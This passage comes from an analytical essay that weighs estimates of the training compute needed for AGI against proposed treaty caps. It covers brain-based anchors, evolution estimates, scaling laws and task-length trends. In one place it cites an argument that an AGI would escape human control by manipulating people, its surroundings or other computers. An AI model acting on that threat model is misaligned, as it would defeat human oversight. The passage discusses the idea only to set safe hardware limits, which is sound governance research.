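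The proof is by contradiction and starts from a puzzle that a computer scientist had already proved intractable. The puzzle supplies examples of questions and answers, and the solver must decide whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program beats guessing. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat guessing. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

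If this proof were right, C*(AGI) would be astronomical and every cap in the previous section would be safe. But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in it. The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source, whereas Dr. Ingenia's come from human behaviour, which is highly structured, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that computers cannot even learn to tell bright images from dark ones, let alone classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they have done for years.

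This objection looks decisive. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method happens to suit it. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which probably learn images so easily because their design suits the structure of images. Even a repaired proof would establish only how quickly the compute required grows with the complexity of the situations, not a number of FLOP. It would also apply to imitating people, while most definitions of AGI only require doing their work.

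Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and call AGI mathematically impossible, which would make C*(AGI) infinite. They argue that humans are complex systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture, and that no model can ever cope with open-ended environments. But people cope with such environments without an exact model of them, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a machine would require one.

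In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2020) argue that computers use too much energy for a superintelligence ever to emerge. Their limit applies only to present-day semiconductor technology, so it doesn't rule out superintelligence on a more efficient kind of computer.

### Computers too small to be dangerous

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI* starts from the opposite end and looks for a computer so weak that no program could make it dangerous. The essay's candidate is the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory that runs at about 25,000 FLOP/s.

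The essay argues that an AGI would have to manipulate people, its physical surroundings or other computers to escape human control. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language, but a plain list of 10,000 English words already fills 75,880 bytes, and a typical vocabulary has twice as many words. Manipulating the surroundings takes some ability to simulate them, but even a crude simulation of a block of 10 × 10 × 10 particles needs 72,000 bytes to store nine 4-byte numbers for each particle before and after. Neither the word list nor the simulation fits in a Commodore's memory. The essay concedes that this is not quite a proof, because a program could compress the word list and a network of many Commodores might be dangerous.

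The argument is still persuasive, but it establishes very little. It gives a lower bound on the memory an AGI needs to run, and does not directly bound the compute needed to train one. If setting each byte takes at least one operation, any system too large for the Commodore's 65,536 bytes of memory takes at least that many operations to produce. MIRI's limit is about 10^19 times higher. Like the bound for multiplication, the Commodore bound is based on what any method has to read or store. Unconditional arguments can use little else, because any stronger argument has to assume something about how the method works.

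The top of the essay's scale is a supercomputer with 60 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which the essayist considers almost certainly powerful enough to run a superintelligent AGI. That is 2.4 trillion times the Commodore's speed. In a later post, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, the essayist judges 2 MiB of storage very likely to be safe, but sets the upper limit at 10^18 FLOP/s, a figure for emulating a whole brain.

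Elsewhere the essay calls the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975, probably safe because people have had that much computing power for half a century without producing an AGI. This is weaker evidence than cryptographers have for their assumptions. Williams notes that modern commerce depends on unproved lower bounds, such as the assumption that no small circuit can factor very large numbers. Cryptographers trust such assumptions because many people have attacked the same well-defined problems for decades and failed. Hardly anyone has spent those decades trying to fit an AGI onto a Cray-1, and the methods behind today's models did not exist for most of that time.

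Some people do not accept even limits this low. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if humans eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them centuries. Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims and reports two objections to the first. Processing live video takes a few operations per pixel, which already exceeds the chip's speed, and the 16 MB of memory it can address seems too little to hold what a person knows. But the video objection would not apply to an AGI that handled only text, and Byrnes calls the memory objection a hunch.

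The LessWrong essay points out that engineers who handle uranium are in a better position, because they have a science for working out how much of it they can safely put together. That science is reliable because the same known laws govern neutrons in every arrangement of the metal, whereas no known law relates compute to intelligence in every program.

### A bound for known methods only

MIRI reasonably replies that C*(K) no longer matters if a treaty stops people from inventing better methods. Let M be the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins, and C_M(K) the least compute with which any of them yields K. A limit is then safe if it is below C_M(K). It is much easier to argue that a limit meets this condition, because people have already tried much of M, including in runs above MIRI's limit, and can see the results. MIRI adds that scaling laws might allow solid predictions once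 a halt has visibly stopped progress in methods and data.

The reply assumes that past training runs explored M well. But M includes every combination of known techniques, and techniques that companies keep secret. The reply also assumes that people know what existing models can do. MIRI itself lists reasons to doubt this, including that evaluators often fail to draw out a model's full abilities and that test results may not carry over to the real world.

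The data have to stay the same too. MIRI's draft leaves larger, older models in use. If those models could write training text for new ones, a training run within the limit would draw on compute that the limit doesn't count. A treaty would have to count that compute or restrict such text.

The heaviest assumption is that the research ban works. If secret research made training f times more efficient, C_M(K) would shrink by the same factor, and a limit L would be safe only while

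C_M(K) > f × L

If f is 100, an undeclared run of 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, could match a 10^24 run that uses the old methods. A hundredfold gain takes a little over four years at the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites for open research. Secret research would presumably be slower, but it might not need much hardware. Byrnes argues that a fundamentally better algorithm could well come from a university group or a start-up, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones.

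The reply still improves MIRI's position by replacing a question nobody knows how to answer with questions about enforcement and safety margins, which inspectors and governments can work on. But it can support a limit only where people have already trained models with that much compute and examined the results. In 2025, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP met that condition, but Aguirre's limit of 10^27 did not.

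## Estimates from brains, lifetimes and evolution

Nobody has trained a system that everyone accepts as an AGI, so an upper bound on the compute required has to be based on the human brain instead of a training run. The brain runs on about 20 watts and takes two or three decades to learn to do human cognitive work. If someone could work out how many operations a computer needs to do what the brain does, that many would be enough for human-level intelligence, given the right software.

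The best-known attempt is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated only the compute needed to run a system that matches the brain, not to train one. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he compares the task to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing one. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

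### Counting what the brain does

Carlsmith gives the most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. A computer could model a spike's effect on the receiving neuron with a single FLOP if the effect is simple, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs in case it isn't. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

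The count leaves out the changes in synapses as the brain learns. Carlsmith expects the compute needed to model them to fit within the same range, though he is unsure. The count also leaves out glia, cells that support neurons and pass some signals. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much compute to model as a neuron, the total would still probably less than double. A more serious worry is that single neurons are more complicated than the count assumes. Researchers have trained a deep neural network to imitate one neuron in detail, and using such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. On the other hand, matching the brain's abilities may take less compute than the count suggests, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate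 more convincing than the reasons for a higher one.

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so scaling up gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20.

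Carlsmith applies the same method to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate would take the network about 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses. The result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", and other reasonable guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

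The physics of erasing information suggests a rough upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary computer erases at least eight bits whenever it adds or multiplies two 8-bit numbers, so even an ideal one could do no more than about 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. This limit applies to the brain only if the brain works like an ordinary computer, because a machine can in theory do arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very little. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't, but he does not consider the argument conclusive.

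Carlsmith's last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, judged the brain to be no better at this than a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either figure.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times as much, at under 10%. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

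### Byrnes's gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes starts from the same count of spikes and arrives at about 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk, and he thinks the firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty, and considers it plausible that synapses in the cortex compute "just some ANDs and ORs".

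Byrnes's more important argument is that an AGI would not need to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes cites emulators of the Super Nintendo, a console that ran at 3 MHz. Emulating it perfectly took a 3 GHz computer, but less exact emulators had already run the same games well on 25 MHz PCs. Someone who understood how the brain learns could likewise write its algorithm directly for a chip. Byrnes would lower the compute estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for this, but admits that he has no justification for the number.

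An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card available in 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives 75% odds that, about three years after people learn how to build an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, one gaming PC with this card could run it at human speed. He stood by those odds in later updates. He thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensated with scale.

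When Byrnes first published his estimate, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AGI, about 3,000 times his figure. He suspects they had an easier test in mind, one that a huge language model might pass by brute force. If so, the estimates are compatible, because an inefficient method can need more compute for an easier task than an efficient method needs for a harder one.

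### One lifetime of computation

These figures are rates for running a system, and the proposed limits mostly concern training. But a brain learns while it runs, and Carlsmith's count includes the cost of learning, so the compute a person uses to grow up is simply the rate multiplied by the time. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^23 FLOP

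The largest published estimate for a real training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That equals the computation a human brain does in about 500 lifetimes at Carlsmith's rate, or about 5,000 at Byrnes's.

| Assumed rate of the brain | 30 years at that rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's count | 10^22 FLOP | The level where MIRI's monitoring would begin |
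| 10^14, Byrnes | 10^23 | A tenth of MIRI's ban line |
| 10^15, more likely than not enough for Carlsmith | 10^24 | MIRI's ban line |
| 10^17, the high end of Carlsmith's count | 10^26 | A fifth of Grok 4 |
| 10^21, very probably enough for Carlsmith | 10^30 | 2,000 times Grok 4 |

MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is the strictest anyone has proposed, and central estimates of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime are at or below it. If these estimates are right, a sufficiently good method could produce a human-level system without exceeding that limit. On Byrnes's figure, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could perform a lifetime's computation in about ten weeks.

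xAI used hundreds of times the estimated compute of a human lifetime to train Grok 4, yet few people would call the result an AGI. Either the estimates of the brain's compute are too low, or today's methods learn far less efficiently than people do, or the calculation leaves out something that a newborn already has.

The second of these looks true regardless of the other two. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Carlsmith's, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million, apparently extrapolating from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. He reports that the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but that animals die of other causes long before that.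 Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the gap. Even if it does, people become competent in 30 years, so an ideal training time of a million years would not make the lifetime estimate any less sufficient.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, another colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimates in a 2020 forecast. Her draft report, which the research organisation Epoch AI has summarised, estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. She defines this as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. Cotra did not know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used several, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

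| Anchor | Reasoning | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The model learns roughly as a person does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The model runs on as much compute as the brain but learns as neural networks do, with lessons of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with lessons of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
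| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with lessons of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | The model runs on as much compute as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and its lessons last years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

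Her lifetime figure of 10^28 is 10,000 times the simple product above, mainly because she added a penalty to reflect that things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower figure would also have implied a substantial chance that a project the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing StarCraft, could already produce a transformative model. Her figure is therefore a guess about how well engineers could copy human learning with the methods of 2020, while the simple product of 10^24 is an estimate of what the brain itself does.

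The neural network anchors depend on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Someone who predicts the next word finds out at once, but someone who runs a company may have to wait years. Cotra derived the number of parameters from the brain's FLOP/s and then used scaling laws to work out how many lessons a network of that size needs. In simplified form:

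training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

At 10^15 FLOP per second of experience, even the short-horizon median of 10^32 FLOP is enough for 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and changing it alone can shift the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses a similar method. It assumes that a model matching one second of the brain's work needs 10^12 to 10^16 parameters, and estimates that training requires 10^12 to 10^26 examples. It treats these as upper bounds because it assumes that the brain devotes its full capacity to each task, which is probably false for most tasks.

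Cotra converted FLOP into dates by adding assumptions about better methods, cheaper chips and growing budgets, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale and the AI boom, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Her assumption about methods is probably one reason her estimate came out so late. She expected training to become twice as efficient every two to three years, or four to eight times as efficient in six years. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, it would become about 700 times as efficient in six years.

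Yudkowsky rejects the whole biological anchors approach because he argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that you can't learn anything useful about one from how much the other consumes. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds.

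Karnofsky's reading is the better one, but it best fits the lifetime and evolution anchors, which rest on real examples because human intelligence did develop through both processes. Nobody has trained a network with 10^32 FLOP, so the neural network and genome anchors extend scaling laws far beyond the training runs behind them and assume that the resulting model would be capable enough. These last two estimates may well be too high, but no example proves that they are sufficient.

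### What a newborn already has

The strongest reason to distrust the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP is that evolution had shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before any baby began to learn. A newborn's brain already has a structure, a set of drives and a way of learning that work well together. On this view, a human childhood is comparable to a short final stage of training after an enormous earlier one.

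*Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the human genome at about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. That is one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 10^14 synapses, so the genome cannot set each synapse individually, and nearly all of what an adult knows must come from learning. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's architecture and learning rules, but he doubts that it added more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error.

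The size of the genome supports his argument less than it may seem to. A safe's eight-digit combination is short but can take up to a hundred million attempts to find. The brain's learning rules may likewise be short but very hard to discover, and nobody can yet say how hard, because nobody knows what they are. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists cannot even reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal.

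Even with the newborn's head start, the lifetime estimate can still be an upper bound on the minimum compute needed, because that minimum covers all possible methods, including those that start with the same advantages. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's work, then some such method reaches human level with about 10^24 FLOP. But an engineer who cannot find it has to use another method, which could take a hundred or a billion times as much compute.

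### How lucky was evolution?

One way to try to avoid the problem is to count the search as well, as Cotra's evolution anchor does. She assumed that about 10^21 creatures with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total of 10^41 FLOP over a billion years works out to a few thousand FLOP/s per creature.

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) made an earlier estimate by counting neurons. It assumed 10^19 insects with about 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, giving 10^25 neurons. It calculated that simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The inputs listed in the paper, however, seem to give 10^34 at the low end. Over a year,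 that rate comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure, and the high-end rate comes to about 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

An engineer could presumably do better than blind selection, which was not directed at intelligence and acted on much else, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to narrow this down. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off 10^41 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which Byrnes's gaming card could do in two minutes. The neuron counts also omit the computation needed to simulate an environment, which evolution didn't need because it happened in the real world. A physically realistic environment could take far more computation than the brains in it, though Shulman and Bostrom suspect that a simpler, artificial one would work better anyway.

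A deeper problem is that Earth may have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone able to ask how likely it was would live on a planet where it did evolve, so its evolution here does not show that it was easy. If it was that hard, simulating Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. A developer might have to simulate a vast number of planets, and 10^41 FLOP would not be an upper bound.

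Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers who exist, or from some relevant group of them. Every evolved civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so our finding the same gives no information about how hard it was. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence counts in favour of hypotheses on which there are many observers. There are far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption favours that hypothesis strongly enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling an empirical question almost entirely by reasoning alone.

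Without the self-indication assumption, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once, since observers could exist without that repetition. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use on their own, and crows and elephants also became clever independently of apes. This makes it less likely that those abilities were the improbable step. But all these animals inherited a nervous system that had evolved only once, and human-level intelligence has also evolved only once, so either step could still have been a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution at most moderately. That may be enough to support the belief that engineers can eventually build AGI, but it doesn't make 10^41 FLOP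 a reliable upper bound.

A brain performs the same number of operations whether evolution found its design easily or by a one-in-10^1000 accident, so luck doesn't affect the estimate of the brain's compute. It does change the value of the head start that evolution gives a newborn, because engineers might take a very long time to find on their own a design that evolution found by a fluke.

### How far the example reaches

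Most definitions of AGI also require a wider range of abilities than one human brain has. No single person can do the work of every profession, so one lifetime of compute is enough for one competent adult, but not for an AI that can replace workers in every profession. A crude fix is to train a thousand specialists separately and combine them into one system. At Carlsmith's rate, that takes at most 10^27 FLOP, which is also the level of Aguirre's cap. It would take less if the specialists shared their early training.

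Either way, the result is a soft upper bound, because Carlsmith's central figure is only more likely than not to be enough. The figure he is confident in gives 10^30 FLOP for a lifetime and 10^33 for a thousand specialists. A government could reasonably treat 10^24 FLOP as possibly enough for a human-level system, but it could not treat any smaller amount as safe, because evolution did not select brains for doing science or programming with as little compute as possible.

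Byrnes quotes Christiano's remark that a chess program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human player. In Byrnes's rough check, superhuman chess seems to take a network of under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. A mind no larger than a crow's, but designed for research, might outdo human scientists.

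The brain is even less useful as a guide to the compute needed for superintelligence. Carlsmith's and Byrnes's rates help estimate the compute needed to run faster or more numerous copies of a human-level system. But a quality superintelligence would have to think better than any human brain, and nature has no example of one whose operations researchers could count.

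## Estimates from scaling laws and pretraining loss

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Unlike estimates based on the brain, it is fitted to trained language models, and anyone with enough chips can test it by training another. But loss only measures how well a model predicts text, so to estimate the compute needed for AGI, researchers also have to assume what loss an AGI would have.

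### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, the next word could be "chocolate" or "music". The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Both shrink slowly. With Hoffmann's constants, doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of the second term.

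The team fitted the constants to more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper, found that the published constants were a poor fit to the data, and calculated new ones.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| The refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

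The two sets of constants predict similar losses, 1.94 and 1.97, for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The predictions differ much more for models far larger than any that exist.

### How long a model can pass for a human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate a model's ability from its loss. A judge reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model produced it. They call the number of tokens the judge needs k, and a higher k means a better model. For example, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end sooner than that.

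Suppose the judge starts with even odds and knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to write any given token. If humans write "chocolate" at a particular point in the text 20% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time, seeing "chocolate" there doubles the odds that a human is writing. For each token, the judge adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. When a human is writing, the total rises on average by L − E per token, because the gap between the model's loss (L) and the irreducible loss (E) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

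To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The judge will be wrong one time in ten, so the average total at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Therefore

k = 1.76 / (L − E)

With Hoffmann's constants, Chinchilla's gap is 0.247, so this ideal judge would catch it after about seven tokens. Human experts miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by assuming that people learn from each token S times more slowly than the ideal judge:

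k = 1.76 × S / (L − E)

If S is 50, an expert needs about 360 tokens to catch Chinchilla.

Barnett and Besiroglu guessed ranges for S and for the length at which a model becomes "transformative", which they use in roughly Cotra's sense. The middle of their ranges is around S = 50 and k = 20,000 tokens, which is about as long as a long scientific paper. The model then needs a gap of

L − E = 1.76 × 50 / 20,000 = 0.0044

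A developer who splits a compute budget C between parameters and text in the best way gets, with Hoffmann's constants,

L − E ≈ 814 × (C/6)^−0.154

Solving for C gives about 10^35 FLOP. The model would have 4 × 10^15 parameters and train on 5 × 10^18 tokens, far more text than people have ever written.

The same calculation with the refitted constants gives 3 × 10^32 FLOP. The estimates of how much compute the model needs differ by a factor of 400, even though the two fits use essentially the same experiments.

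The estimate depends even more on the guesses about the judge. Barnett and Besiroglu put S between about 10 and 290 and the length between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, with a 15% chance of a value below each range and a 15% chance of one above it. With Hoffmann's constants, a slow judge and a short text give 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while a quick judge and a long text give about 10^45. Companies have already used more compute than the low estimate, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted their forecast to account for the absence of a transformative model.

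### Why this is an upper bound, and what could break it

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound. They assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. A developer who wants competence, not imitation, may therefore need far less compute.

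The bound could fail if the scaling law doesn't hold for much larger models. The model in the example has about 260,000 times as many parameters as the largest one in Hoffmann's fit.

The estimate also depends on whether E is the unpredictability of human text. Hoffmann's team fitted E together with the other constants rather than measuring it separately, and the refit changed it by 0.13, about 30 times the 0.0044 gap the example requires. If today's kind of network can only approach a loss slightly above the true minimum, some gap will remain however much compute the developer uses, and an expert will eventually notice it.

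The assumption that imitation requires competence is plausible for a proof or a working program, which a judge can check. It is less plausible for a paper about an experiment, since a model could write a convincing account of laboratory work without being able to do any. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to use any tools and take unlimited time, which makes the assumption more plausible. But a better judge has a lower S, which raises the compute requirement, to about 10^46 FLOP for an ideal judge with an S of 1.

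A model that imitates its training text also imitates the people who wrote it, most of whom were not experts in what they wrote about. Developers could train only on expert work, but there is much less of it. The method also does not extend to quality superintelligence, because a judge could tell a model that wrote better than any human apart from a human.

Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring S by asking people to tell model text from human text and comparing their accuracy with an ideal judge's. This would be cheap and would narrow the estimate a good deal, but it wouldn't establish how long a text a model must be able to pass off as human to count as AGI.

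### Compute and the length of tasks

Other estimates compare compute directly with what models can do, without using pretraining loss. The usual measure of capability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times people on a set of mostly programming tasks, then finds the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an online essay, plots these lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fits a line in which tasks get about five times as long for every tenfold increase in compute. The essay guesses that a "weak" artificial superintelligence could do a task that takes a person 100 years, and a "strong" one a task that takes 5,000 years. Extending the line gives about 10^35 FLOP for the first and 10^37 for the second.

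The essay acknowledges several problems with the fit. Compute accounts for 73% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.73), and release date predicts task length better. The line also mixes the effect of more compute with that of better methods. For example, Qwen2 72B took roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. Compute estimates were missing for several of the best reasoning models. A fit to GPT models alone was better, but it had just four points and a lower slope, with tasks 3.2 times as long for ten times the compute.

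One reader also objected that reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of training, so a trend from years when pretraining dominated would be a poor guide to later models. Another noted that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both relied on reinforcement learning, were already above a line drawn through the older GPT models. A third had tried something similar by asking OpenAI's o3 to guess the "effective" compute of OpenAI's models, a method the reader admitted doesn't really make sense. From those guesses, the reader estimated that month-long tasks would require about 3,000 times o3's effective compute and might become possible in early 2029.

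The models of 2026 allow a rough check. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. That is 180 times as long, so the essay's line implies about 1,800 times as much compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Opus 4.6 near 4 × 10^28. But *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. He didn't say which ones, but if Opus 4.6 was among them, the line overestimated its compute by a factor of roughly 400 or more.

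METR's measurements are too noisy for an exact comparison. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Even 5 hours would correspond to about 10^28 FLOP on the line. Better methods and reinforcement learning evidently increased the length of tasks models can complete much more than extra compute did, so the essay's estimate of 10^35 FLOP for its "weak" superintelligence is probably much too high. It also isn't an upper bound, since nobody has shown that task length keeps rising with compute that far.

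### How large a run could be by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4 and 200 times Aguirre's proposed cap. The table compares it with the figures above.

| Target | Estimated compute | Multiple of a 2030 run |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human over 20,000 tokens, Hoffmann's constants | 10^35 FLOP | About 600,000 |
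| The same, refitted constants | 3 × 10^32 | About 1,500 |
| 100-year tasks | 10^35 | About 500,000 |
| 5,000-year tasks | 10^37 | About 50 million |

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* uses a larger maximum of 10^31 FLOP, based on 500,000 Nvidia GB300 units running for a year. That requires 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s per unit, about the speed of a full rack of 72 chips. With 500,000 single chips, the total would be closer to 10^29 FLOP, in line with Epoch's estimate. With that much compute, the essay's trend line gives a task length of about three days, instead of the essay's figure of two and a half months.

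The essay concludes that superintelligence is a very long way off unless software or hardware breaks the trend. That conclusion needs a lower bound on the compute required, but neither the line nor Barnett and Besiroglu's method provides one. With S = 50, a training run of 10^26 FLOP gives a model that an expert would recognize as a machine after 800 to 1,400 tokens, depending on the constants. Yet models trained with about that much compute can do hours of programming work.

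### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. AI companies normally keep these figures secret. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining loss is the best single measure of progress and that companies should agree on limits based on it.

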